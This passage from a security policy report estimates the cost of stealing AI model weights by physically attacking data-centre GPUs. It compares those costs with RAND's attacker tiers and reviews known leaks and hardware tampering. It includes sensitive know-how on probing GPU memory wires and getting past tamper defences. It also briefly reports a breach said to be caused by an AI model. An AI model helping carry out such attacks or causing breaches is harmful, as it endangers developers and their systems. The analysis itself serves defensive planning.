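Laboratories that certify smartcards compare such attacks by scoring their difficulty under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating product security. The European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a document from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Evaluators give each attack one score for identification, which means devising it and showing that it works, and another for exploitation, which means repeating it on another device from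 written instructions. The final score is the sum of the two.

The table applies the rules to Tarnovsky's attack. The scores are an illustration and assume that he used between 30 and 100 chips.

| Factor | Highest score (identification, exploitation) | Tarnovsky's attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 6, 10 | 5, 3 | Months to develop, under a day to repeat |
| Expertise | 7, 6 | 5, 4 | An expert in both phases |
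| Knowledge of the design | 9, 5 | 0, 0 | No confidential documents |
| Access to samples | 3, 6 | 2, 0 | 30 to 100 chips, then one |
| Equipment | 7, 8 | 5, 6 | High-end FIB workstation |
| Special test samples from the maker | 9, none | 0, none | Ordinary chips |
| Total | | 17, 13 | Combined score of 30 |

A chip counts as resistant to attackers of moderate potential if the easiest successful attack on it scores 25 to 30, and to attackers of high potential, the top band, if that attack scores 31 or more. If Tarnovsky had used more than 100 chips, his attack would have scored 31 and the chip would have moved into the top band, even though the extra chips cost only pennies each.

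A GPU would distort the score in the opposite direction. Using fewer than ten samples adds no points, which is sensible for smartcards, but nine GPUs at an assumed $30,000 each cost $270,000. The top band also has no upper limit, so it could include both a $200,000 attack and a $100 million one.

Equipment scores have a similar problem. ENISA classes tools that cost more than €200,000 as "bespoke", but warns that this figure is the purchase price, not the cost of an attack. CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, says in its training slides that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly.

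The score also leaves out most of the difficulty of getting into a data centre. The rules assume that the attacker can buy samples and study them without a time limit. An attacker could develop a GPU attack this way, but would have to carry out the final theft on a machine that holds the weights.

ENISA's separation of the two phases and its example of when an attack becomes impractical are more useful here than the total. An attack that takes a week is useless if the card holds only its owner's keys and the bank cancels them within days of a loss. A year-long attack could still be worthwhile if the card holds a key that the whole system shares. Model weights are closer to the shared key, although their commercial value falls during that year.

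Skorobogatov argues in *Copy Protection in Modern Microcontrollers* that any chip can be broken with enough time and resources, and that what matters is whether it can withstand a multimillion-dollar attack or fails against a $10 one. GPUs differ from smartcards in several ways that affect the cost of an attack.

### What makes a GPU harder

A GPU has far more wires to read. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* reports that over 1,000 wires connect the processor to each stack of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and that they are packed too densely for an ordinary circuit board. Of these, 1,024 carry data, according to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. An H100 has five stacks and therefore 5,120 data wires.

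The attacker need not read all 5,120 wires at once, because the weights stay the same and the GPU reads them again for each request. Dividing 80 GB among the wires gives about 16 MB each, which would take 0.02 seconds to transfer at HBM3's full speed of 6.4 billion bits a second per wire. The attacker would spend nearly all the time reaching the wires. If placing the needles took an hour each time, an attacker with one needle would need 5,120 hours per GPU, or 30 weeks of continuous work. Eight needles would reduce that to 640 hours, or just under four weeks.

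Those signals are also much faster than a smartcard's. A needle adds an electrical load to the wire it touches, and at billions of bits a second even a small load can corrupt the signal. The attacker could try to slow the memory down, as TEE.fail did with server memory, but would need a way to do so without stopping the service or alerting its owner.

Heat is another obstacle. An H100 can use up to 700 watts, and its cooler sits on top of the package that the attacker has to open. Skorobogatov's token ran on a small battery and needed no cooling. The attacker would have to design a new way to cool the GPU while keeping room for the probes, and a mistake could destroy the chip in seconds.

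Mistakes would cost far more than they did for Tarnovsky, who could ruin a hundred chips for less than the price of an hour at the microscope. Ruining a hundred GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $3 million. An attacker could learn to open the package on broken or obsolete GPUs, but would need working ones for the final rehearsals.

Whether an attacker can edit the processor's own circuits depends partly on the type of FIB machine. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) notes that chips made on processes below 7 nanometres have features finer than most common FIB tools can resolve. According to jonathan h, machines that use gallium ions can work down to about 7 nanometres, and helium machines, which cost three to five times as much, down to 1 or 2. This is consistent with the paper's claim because helium machines are less common. The wires between the GPU and its memory are much coarser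 than the transistors, so this limit mainly affects an attacker who wants to alter the processor itself.

### What makes a GPU easier

The attacker's greatest advantage is that the weights are unencrypted in HBM and as they leave the memory stack. Tarnovsky, by contrast, had to reach the core of the Infineon chip because the rest of it held encrypted data. He also had to get past the mesh, light sensors and software traps that could disable the chip.

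NVIDIA describes no comparable tamper response for its GPU packages, and such defences are still at the proposal stage. A talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) covered a sensor that would destroy a valuable chip if someone tampered with it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an enclosure that would show evidence of tampering with an accelerator, and estimates that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. At $300,000 a person-year, the design work would cost $600,000 to $3 million, which is small compared with the value of frontier weights. Fitting and inspecting the enclosures would cost extra.

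An attacker could also buy some of the mapping. Yole Group sells an analysis of a Hopper package that covers the processor, the interposer and the floorplan. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a structural analysis of the memory in a newer server. These studies examine dismantled parts and do not recover live data, but they could save an attacker some time and some practice GPUs.

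A thief can also tolerate some errors in the weights, unlike in an encryption key, which a single wrong bit makes useless. Developers routinely round a model's weights to fewer bits with little loss of quality, so small random errors would probably do limited harm. Being unable to read an entire wire would be more serious, because the same part of many weights would be missing.

### A model spread across many GPUs

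A model with one trillion parameters (learned numbers) fills 1 terabyte if each parameter takes one byte. That is 12.5 times the memory of an 80 GB GPU, so the model needs at least 13 GPUs. If only 90 per cent of the memory is in the protected region, as in the example by Gu and colleagues, it needs 14. A developer whose servers hold eight GPUs each would probably use 16.

| Memory per GPU | GPUs needed at one byte per parameter | At half a byte |
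|---|---|---|
| 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| 192 GB | 6 | 3 |
| 288 GB | 4 | 2 |

Newer GPUs have more data wires as well as more memory, but the total number of wires across the GPUs holding a model still falls because fewer GPUs are needed. Four 288 GB GPUs have 32,768 data wires (8,192 each), compared with 66,560 for thirteen H100s. Splitting a model therefore protects it less as memory per GPU grows, unless models grow equally fast.

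An attacker could reuse the same method on each GPU. NCC Group's *Microcontroller Readback Protection* says that repeating an attack generally costs much less than developing it, and Tarnovsky's figures are consistent with this. But the attacker would still have to do the physical work on each package, and would risk failure each time. If each package has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, the chance that all 13 survive is 0.9^13, or about 25 per cent. For four packages it is 66 per cent.

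A failed attempt need not end the operation, though, because the developer's system would normally load the same part of the model onto a replacement GPU, which the attacker could then try to open. At a 90 per cent success rate, 13 successes take about 14 attempts on average, and at 50 per cent they take 26. The greater risk to the attacker is that someone investigates why the GPUs keep failing.

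A dishonest operator who could reuse one altered GPU for every part of the model would need to alter only one. A developer could prevent this reuse by assigning each part of the model to a particular GPU and checking the GPU's identity at every restart. Nobody has published a test of either the attack or the defence.

### Low, middle and high estimates

Prices for laboratory time have not changed much. In 2018 Skorobogatov found FIB machines for rent at less than $100 an hour, and jonathan h gives a range of $100 to $350, with a university operator available for $165 an hour. The comment's total of under $1,000 follows from these rates and an editing time of less than an hour. The estimate is informal, and the comment misidentifies the H100's manufacturing process. jonathan h has advertised jobs at TamperSec, which makes protective enclosures for AI hardware, and so has a commercial interest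 in such attacks looking cheap.

Even if that figure is accurate, it covers only the edit. The attacker would first have to work out which circuit to change and learn to change it without breaking the GPU. Labour and practice therefore make up most of the following estimates, which are for a one-terabyte model on 80 GB GPUs.

| Item | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Alter one GPU so that it releases its own memory, and reuse it | Tap the memory wires, eight at a time | Tap the memory wires, one at a time |
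| Specialists, at $300,000 a year each | 3 for one year: $0.9 million | 10 for two years: $6 million | 30 for four years: $36 million |
| Equipment | 500 hours of rental at $350, and a $300,000 test server: $0.5 million | 2 probing stations at $2.5 million: $5 million | 13 probing stations at $2.5 million: $32.5 million |
| Practice GPUs, at $30,000 each | 10: $0.3 million | 50: $1.5 million | 300: $9 million |
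| Work on the target | 1 package: $0.1 million | 13 packages: $2.9 million | 26 packages, half of which fail: $40.7 million |
| Access to the target | None, because the attacker is the operator | $2 million | $10 million |
| Total | $1.8 million | $17 million | $128 million |

The cost of the work on the target includes two specialists at $150 an hour each and one replacement GPU per package. The low case adds 100 hours of rented laboratory time. The middle and high cases use the 640 and 5,120 hours calculated above. All the prices and quantities except the rental rate are assumptions, including the $30,000 for a GPU and the price of a probing station, which nobody sells for this purpose.

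The high estimate is about seventy times the low one, mainly because they are for different attacks. The low estimate depends on a shortcut that might not exist, while the high one assumes that nothing except the method can be shared or reused. Changing a single assumption can also have a large effect. The middle estimate would rise from $17 million to $35 million if the attacker read one wire at a time instead of eight.

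All three totals are the costs of a successful programme. The attacker might spend $128 million and find that no GPU keeps running with its memory wires exposed.

Time limits the slower methods more than money does. In the middle case, two stations working continuously would take about 25 weeks to read all 13 GPUs. If the weights lose half their value every four months, about 37 per cent of that value would remain by then. The high case would take about 14 months and leave 9 per cent. An attacker could buy more stations to finish sooner, but would then have to install and hide more equipment in the data centre.

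A second theft from the same GPU design would cost about $0.1 million in the low case, $5 million in the middle case and $51 million in the high case, because the attacker would pay again only for the work on the target and the access.

### Fault injection, identity keys and cooled memory

Other physical attacks might avoid the memory wires. In fault injection, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip, for example with a laser or a voltage change, to cause a useful error such as skipping a security check. ENISA notes that a fault can be useful even if it succeeds only once in 10 or 100 attempts. *Black-Box Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Memory* describes a laser attack on a chip that protected the master secret of a cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers could buy practice chips freely from component resellers. Attackers have used voltage faults to defeat the Xbox One's security, but nobody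 appears to have published a fault attack that defeats the confidential mode of an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers voltage faults to be within reach of commercially available tools, along with power or electromagnetic measurements against small signing and encryption circuits. It expects physical attacks by capable adversaries to be realistic but "selective rather than industrial". That would reassure a regulator who wanted to stop people from unlocking thousands of chips more than it would reassure the owner of a single valuable model.

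A thief could also try to extract a GPU's identity key, which is far smaller than a model. Gu and colleagues report that only the GPU's security processor can read it. According to a comment by jonathan h, extracting such a key would be simpler than altering the processor's logic, but the comment offers no experimental evidence. The key alone would not be enough, because the developer's key server would still require a valid report from the CPU. TEE.fail showed that a thief who can forge that report has little need for the GPU's key.

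*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey of the field, suggests that an attacker might also chill GPU memory and read it after a reset, but it reports no such attack on HBM. The HBM stacks are fixed inside the package, so the attacker could not simply move them to another machine. Gu and colleagues also describe how the H100 erases its memory before another user can have the GPU. An attacker would have to prevent that erasure or get to the memory before it happened.

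## Attacker budgets compared with attack costs

On the estimates above, an invasive attack on a GPU package might cost from $1.8 million to $128 million, and a memory-bus attack about $3 million, counting labour and an insider. Whether these costs would deter an attacker depends on the attacker's budget. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five tiers and gives each a budget.

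### The five tiers

RAND calls the tiers operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each describes the resources behind a single operation and includes all the capabilities of the tiers below it.

| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
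| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad ability in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools and servers, but no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major cyberattack infrastructure, but only insiders have access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the ability to intercept communications |
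| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The same country can appear in two tiers. The top cyber-capable nations can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they can give only a handful of operations OC5 priority.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces the tier definitions unchanged and applies them to the theft of techniques and design know-how. The dollar limits are therefore the same as in 2024, although the equipment for attacking server memory has become much cheaper since then.

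It is unclear how much of the labour the budgets cover. One hundred people at $300,000 a year, the salary assumed in the earlier cost estimates, would cost $30 million, three times the whole OC4 budget. Either the people are paid much less than that, or the budget leaves out staff already on the payroll. This matters because wages make up about half of the middle estimate for an invasive attack.

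The budgets also exclude the infrastructure in the last column. A state that already owns a laboratory for examining foreign chips would not have to spend an OC5 operation's budget on buying one or training staff to use it. The budgets therefore understate what the upper tiers can do, probably most of all for the leading states.

### How feasible experts thought physical attacks were

RAND also estimated how likely each tier is to succeed with each of 38 attack methods. It interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The experts gave initial estimates and commented on tentative scores over several rounds, partly in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong.

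The results are expert judgements, not measured success rates. RAND describes each score as a "center of mass" of opinion because some experts gave ranges or comments that could not be averaged. RAND overruled an expert only when evidence contradicted the claim, such as when one called a method infeasible for a group that had already used it.

The scores below are for the physical methods. A score of 1 means up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60, 4 means 60 to 80, and 5 means more than 80.

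| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Planting portable devices, such as infected USB drives | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical access to devices elsewhere, such as in an employee's home | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Evading physical access controls, such as digital locks and cameras | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
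| Break-in by armed agents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Takeover of the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

OC1 and OC2 have the same score in every row, so the experts evidently thought a tenfold increase in budget would make little difference to a lone outsider. OC3 does much better at direct access, probably because the tier includes insiders.

The table's row on penetrating hardware security is the closest to an attack on an accelerator. It gives chip makers some support, because even a top-priority operation by a leading state has only a 40 to 60 per cent chance of success, lower than for any other method in the table except a military takeover. RAND writes that probably only large organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop the necessary expertise, but it considers the attacks within reach of skilled states.

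However, the row covers a wide range of attacks. RAND's examples include freezing memory to read leftover data, disturbing a chip's clock or voltage, removing its packaging and firing a laser at its transistors. Some of these are far cheaper than a memory-bus attack, which reads the memory wires of a running GPU, so the score for that attack alone could be lower. It could also be higher now, because the experts gave their opinions before the interposer attacks of 2025 and 2026.

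RAND also counts an attack as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several further steps remain, so the scores are not the chances of stealing the weights. It assumes that the victim is an average technology company with only basic security, plus any specific defence the method is meant to overcome. Multiplying the scores for direct access and hardware penetration would not give the chance of a complete theft either, because each score already accounts for the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier steps.

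RAND describes the attacker inconsistently. Its explanation of the scores refers to the most capable actor in each tier, but the note below the scores refers to an arbitrary one. These two actors differ most in OC3, where a technician with keys to the server room and a criminal gang abroad share a single score.

The experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the lower tiers, and less about physical attacks than about ordinary hacking, so the scores that matter most here are among the least certain.

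A low score is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If an OC4 operation has a 30 per cent chance of penetrating the hardware, the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83 per cent. Five operations at the full OC4 budget would cost $50 million. The operations would not be fully independent if they used the same method, but a state could vary the method or the target.

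### Budgets set against costs

The next table compares each budget with the estimated costs. The percentages show how much of the budget an attack would use. The memory-bus figure includes $2 million for an insider.

| Tier and budget | Memory-bus attack, $3 million | Invasive attack, low, $1.8 million | Invasive attack, middle, $17 million | Invasive attack, high, $128 million | Skill, time and access |
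|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, $1,000 | Equipment only | No | No | No | Lacks all three |
| OC2, $10,000 | Equipment only | No | No | No | Might be able to follow a published method, but has only weeks and no access |
| OC3, $1 million | Method, but not the insider | No | No | No | Security skills, but probably no experience of opening chips; months; access only for insiders |
| OC4, $10 million | Yes, 30% | Yes, 18%, with the operator's help | Only if wages are outside the budget | No | Enough people and good prospects of access, but only a year |
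| OC5, $1 billion | Yes, 0.3% | Yes, 0.2%, with the operator's help | Yes, 1.7% | Yes, 13% | Skill and time; access likely but not certain |

An amateur can afford the interposer but very little else. DDRop's parts cost $159 per interposer only when ordered for ten, and that order would exceed the budget. Buying TEE.fail's equipment would leave almost no money for a practice server. The amateur would also have only a few days to learn a method that took experienced researchers far longer to develop.

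Reaching the server is harder still. The experts gave an amateur at most a one-in-five chance of direct physical access, even at a company with basic security. At that level, RAND assumes the weights are mainly in a cloud provider's guarded data centres. The attacker would also need to control the server's operating system. An amateur could avoid the guards by forging an attestation report on their own server, but a developer's list of known machines would stop that.

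The published interposer attacks have made the most difference to OC3. Ten security professionals could adapt a published method for about $0.3 million in labour and equipment, less than a third of their budget, but they could not also pay an insider $2 million. That price may be too high, because the experts gave OC3 a 60 to 80 per cent chance of succeeding with bribes, which would make little sense if a useful insider usually cost more than the tier's entire budget. If an insider agreed to help for $0.5 million, the whole operation would cost about $0.8 million, which is within the tier's budget.

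This inference has a weakness, because a bribe counts as successful if it brings the group any closer to the weights. Bribing an engineer to talk probably costs less than bribing a technician to open a server and install a device in it. But some members of OC3 are insiders who already have access and may need only a partner who understands the hardware.

Whether an OC4 attacker could fund the middle estimate within its $10 million limit depends on whether the budget must cover wages. The estimate is $17 million, including about $8.5 million in wages, which counts the specialists' time on the target. Without wages, the cost is about $9 million, just within the limit. Even then, the attack would take too long, because the estimate assumes two years of development and 25 weeks of reading memory, while an OC4 operation lasts one year. The high estimate exceeds the budget even without wages. Subtracting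 $36 million in wages for development and $40 million in wages for work on the target still leaves about $52 million.

An OC4 operation could still use a method that its sponsor had developed earlier. In the middle case, a second theft from the same GPU design would cost about $5 million and take about half a year. RAND criticises the common practice of judging an attack's feasibility by its full cost, because a state maintains and reuses its capabilities and so pays only the additional cost of each operation. A chip maker who compares the full $17 million with a $10 million budget would therefore wrongly conclude that a state that had already developed the method could not afford the attack.

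For a leading state running an OC5 operation, even the high estimate is about an eighth of the budget. The programme would take about five years, including development, and cost an average of about $25 million a year. RAND notes that the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and that North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on them. The programme's average annual cost would be less than 1 per cent of the American figure and 3 to 6 per cent of the North Korean one.

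Staffing would not be a serious constraint either. The high estimate assumes 30 specialists for four years, and an OC5 operation has 1,000 people. Not all of them would know how to open a chip, but an OC5 operation is defined as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. If the attack failed, it would probably be because no GPU keeps working with its memory wires exposed, or because the team could not keep its equipment in the data centre for long enough. More money would only partly help with the second problem.

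The dishonest data-centre operator does not fit any of RAND's tiers, which combine money, skill and access into a single ranking. Apart from insiders, RAND's attackers start OC1 to OC3 operations with no access to the victim. A cloud company has the budget of a business and more access than most insiders. The low estimate of $1.8 million was for this kind of attacker. A company with revenue in the hundreds of millions could easily afford that, and would not have to get past any guards.

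### Why a budget is not willingness to pay

A budget is the most that an attacker could spend, and the attacker will spend it only if the operation is worth more than the alternatives. In the high estimate, the attack costs $128 million, and only 9 per cent of the weights' original value might remain by the time the attacker had read the memory. If the programme had a 50 per cent chance of success, the middle of the experts' range for OC5, the weights would originally have to be worth about $2.8 billion to the state to justify the spending. By the same calculation, they would have to be worth about $90 million in the middle case, where 37 per cent of the value would remain.

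The range given earlier for a leading state was $40 million to $9 billion, so the middle-cost attack would be worthwhile over most of that range. The high-cost attack would be worthwhile only towards the top, even though the state could afford both. These thresholds are based on a score for hardware attacks in general and on the assumption that the weights lose value at a commercial rate. Weights that a state wanted for military purposes might keep their value for longer.

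An OC5 operation also uses people whom the state could employ elsewhere. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these operations, so a state would have to weigh stealing a model against other objectives, such as access to an adversary's military communications. The financial cost would matter less to the state than giving up those objectives.

RAND notes that many people consider physical attacks riskier than hacking, because discovery is more likely and the penalties are often heavier. It adds that a capable adversary can hire local criminals anonymously if the target is easy to reach. That would probably not work for an invasive attack, which needs specialists beside the machine for weeks or months. The specialists' training and equipment would also help investigators trace them to a state, a point RAND makes about people who carry out armed break-ins.

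The scores already include some of this reluctance, because RAND asked the experts to consider whether an attacker would be willing to proceed if the attack were necessary to steal the weights. The scores therefore don't account for the availability of cheaper routes, which in practice may be the main reason not to open a GPU. The experts gave OC5 more than an 80 per cent chance of success with bribes, with social engineering and with attacks on the equipment and services a company uses.

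Some copies of the weights may be easier to steal than those in a server. *Security*, a talk on data-centre and model-weight security, says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but predicts that developers will increasingly keep them in data centres. As long as easier-to-steal copies exist, even an attacker with $1 billion has little reason to open an accelerator.

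Attackers who could afford a cheap attack may still be unwilling to carry it out. A criminal group with a $1 million budget may have no buyer for a model and may prefer to spend the money on ransomware. A rival company has more to gain but also more to lose, since it could face prosecutions and lose customers if its device were found in a competitor's server. These attackers might change their minds if a sponsor commissioned the theft and provided both the money and the buyer.

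### What it takes to resist each tier

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to the five tiers. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. The physical requirements become much stricter at each step:

- **SL2:** Guards admit only authorised people, and the data centre restricts and logs visits.
- **SL3:** Staff frequently search the premises for intruders, and routinely for unauthorised devices.
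- **SL4:** No one person or pair can reach the machines without further approval, and nobody may bring phones, laptops or other digital devices near them.
- **SL5:** Everyone with access works under supervision, and staff rigorously inspect devices as a matter of routine.

The searches at SL3 are the first measure in this list with a good chance of finding an interposer, provided staff look inside the servers. SL5 was not achievable when RAND wrote in 2024, and RAND expected that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

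Confidential computing first appears at SL4. RAND placed each defence by finding the lowest attacker tier at which the corresponding attack scores above 1, then adjusting the result in discussion with experts. Hardware penetration first scores above 1 at OC4, so this rule puts protection against it at SL4. If the new interposer attacks raised the OC3 score to 2, the rule would put that protection at SL3, which developers are much closer to reaching.

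The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing would be a major improvement, but they disagreed sharply about the upper levels as a whole. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a related split among the 20 experts they consulted. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, whereas most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence specialists probably know more about what states can do, but much of their evidence is secret, so others cannot check it.

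AI developers' voluntary policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, tie security requirements to a model's capabilities. According to RAND, such policies often define security levels by the attackers a model should withstand, but in 2024 they did not yet contain concrete plans for security measures. A developer could therefore promise to resist a class of attacker without specifying whether that attacker might open a server.

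The group described in a commitment can also differ from the attackers that security has to stop. Anthropic's 2025 promise covers models that could help a state weapons programme, but the attackers trying to steal those models could be much more capable than the programme that might benefit from them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues believe that most frontier developers might already have many of the measures in the two lowest of their security levels, and that a normal company could probably achieve the third. The fourth and fifth would change how a company operates and might require government support. The levels are for protecting know-how, but each also requires the corresponding protection for weights. On this view, developers can realistically aim to stop criminals and insiders, but not yet the states that could afford an invasive attack.

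A developer that claimed to resist OC4 would have trouble meeting RAND's benchmark for SL4 with its accelerators. The benchmark requires the trusted execution environment to protect against physical attacks, and RAND noted that the GPU versions lacked this protection in 2024. With Blackwell, the developer could satisfy the requirement if it covers only taps on the links between chips, but not if it also covers the plaintext in HBM.

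Guards and searches can compensate for this, but RAND's SL4 also requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail completely. Confidential computing on current GPUs is not an independent layer against an invasive attack, because it relies on the data centre to keep the attacker away from the package.

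## Physical access and recorded thefts

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing model weights by physically attacking an accelerator. In the known cases, people obtained models and AI trade secrets through stolen credentials, software flaws or access the owner had given them. But states have tampered with other kinds of hardware, and sometimes kept it secret for years.

### Leaked and stolen models

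The best-known leak involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later someone posted a copy publicly. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating. The French developer Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an employee of an early customer released one of Mistral's older models. People used the leaked copy even though it stored each weight in fewer bits than the original.

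Outsiders have also broken in, most recently at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October, and investigators attributed it to a well-known criminal group that wanted money. On 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and the next day an intruder used the provider to reach those machines.

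UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, states that the "partially created" models were accessed in the first breach. Fireworks did not know this at first. The company initially stated that no customers' models or datasets had been accessed, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), and corrected this about a month later. Incomplete weights may be of little use to a thief, so the case shows that criminals reached model files, but not that they took a working model.

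The weights may not have been the target. 林 links the breach to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell access to AI models at a victim's expense. Google's researchers found that such fraud can cost a victim up to $100,000 a day. These criminals need working accounts and computers, but do not have to find a buyer for a stolen model.

TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes earlier software attacks on three companies that host AI models. Researchers from the security company Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of the containers (software partitions) that separate customers, and reached other customers' private models and data. The companies fixed the flaws. ANSSI recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra defence against this kind of attack by another customer on the same machine.

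Attackers sometimes need no skill to gain access to private models. An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a private API key on GitHub. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that the key gave access to at least 60 private models and still worked nearly two months after a security company had warned the employee. The key didn't allow people to download the models' weights, but it let them query the models, which would have been enough for someone who only wanted to use them.

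### Trade secrets copied by an insider

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole files he already had access to. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files. They covered Google's AI chips, networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The reported list does not include model weights, but an insider who could copy weights the same way would have no reason to tamper with a GPU to get them.

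According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his Google ID card several times, which made it look as though he was at the office. An electronic lock records which card opened a door, not who was carrying it, so a data centre that relies on cards alone would have the same weakness.

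In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The judge threw out part of the verdict in August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that taking them would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, though Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

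Ding's sentence gives some idea of S, the penalty in the decision rule. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months. In the worked example of ten attempts on a GPU, the penalty would have to be as bad to the attacker as losing about $350 million to deter him.

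A company that benefits from a theft may have more to lose. In October 2026 the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*), but this came more than three years after his last upload. Weights that lost half their commercial value every four months would have lost over 99.9 per cent of it by then, so a company that stole weights could have made most of its profit before any sanctions.

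### Hardware that states altered

Governments have used physical attacks to get information they valued highly. From 1976 to 1984, the Soviet Union had bugs inside 16 IBM electric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The bugs sensed the movement of the typing mechanism and transmitted what people typed. American investigators found them only after shipping the equipment home and X-raying it. The typewriters had no software or network connection to attack, so bugging them required physical access, as would attacking an accelerator whose owner had closed every software route.

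In 2014, journalists published a 2010 internal document from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, that describes an operation closer to the present problem. The agency intercepted servers and network equipment on their way to its targets, installed implants, repackaged the equipment and sent it on, so it did not need to get anyone into the targets' buildings.

A state can also control the manufacturer. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold other governments machines whose codes they could break. Journalists revealed the full arrangement only in 2020.

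In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the claim, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The proven cases show that states can tamper with hardware in transit or at its source, but none of them involves an AI accelerator.

Interception could make an invasive attack easier, because a state could open and alter GPUs in its own laboratory before they reached the data centre, without having to avoid guards or keep a service running. But it would not know which part of a model each GPU would later hold. If a model is split into 13 parts and each altered GPU is equally likely to hold any of them, the attacker needs about 41 altered GPUs on average to collect every part. For a model in four parts, the average is about eight. Fewer would be enough if the developer's system moved the parts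 around at each restart.

The altered GPUs would still have to pass attestation, run reliably and send a terabyte of data out of the data centre without anyone noticing. Nobody has publicly shown that a GPU can be altered to do this.

### Why the record is incomplete

The lack of a known physical theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. The owner may never notice that someone copied the weights, and a state that took them has good reason to keep quiet. If five thefts had taken place, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent.

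Attackers have also had easier options than physical attacks. Most AI models run without confidential computing, so a thief who breaks into the host's software has little need to attack the hardware. Rivals can get part of a model's ability by distillation.

The cases therefore support the reply that attackers take the cheapest route, at least for criminals and insiders, who account for most of the cases. They provide little evidence about what a leading state would do if it wanted a model's weights and could not get them through software or people.

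If a December 2026 Financial Times report is right, a capable state probably still has cheaper ways to steal model weights than opening a GPU. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the report placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes the same report as placing them below that level. The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the story.

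AI could make software attacks even cheaper, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also reports OpenAI's argument that AI can help defenders find flaws first. If they do, physical attacks would become relatively more attractive.

### Who can reach a server

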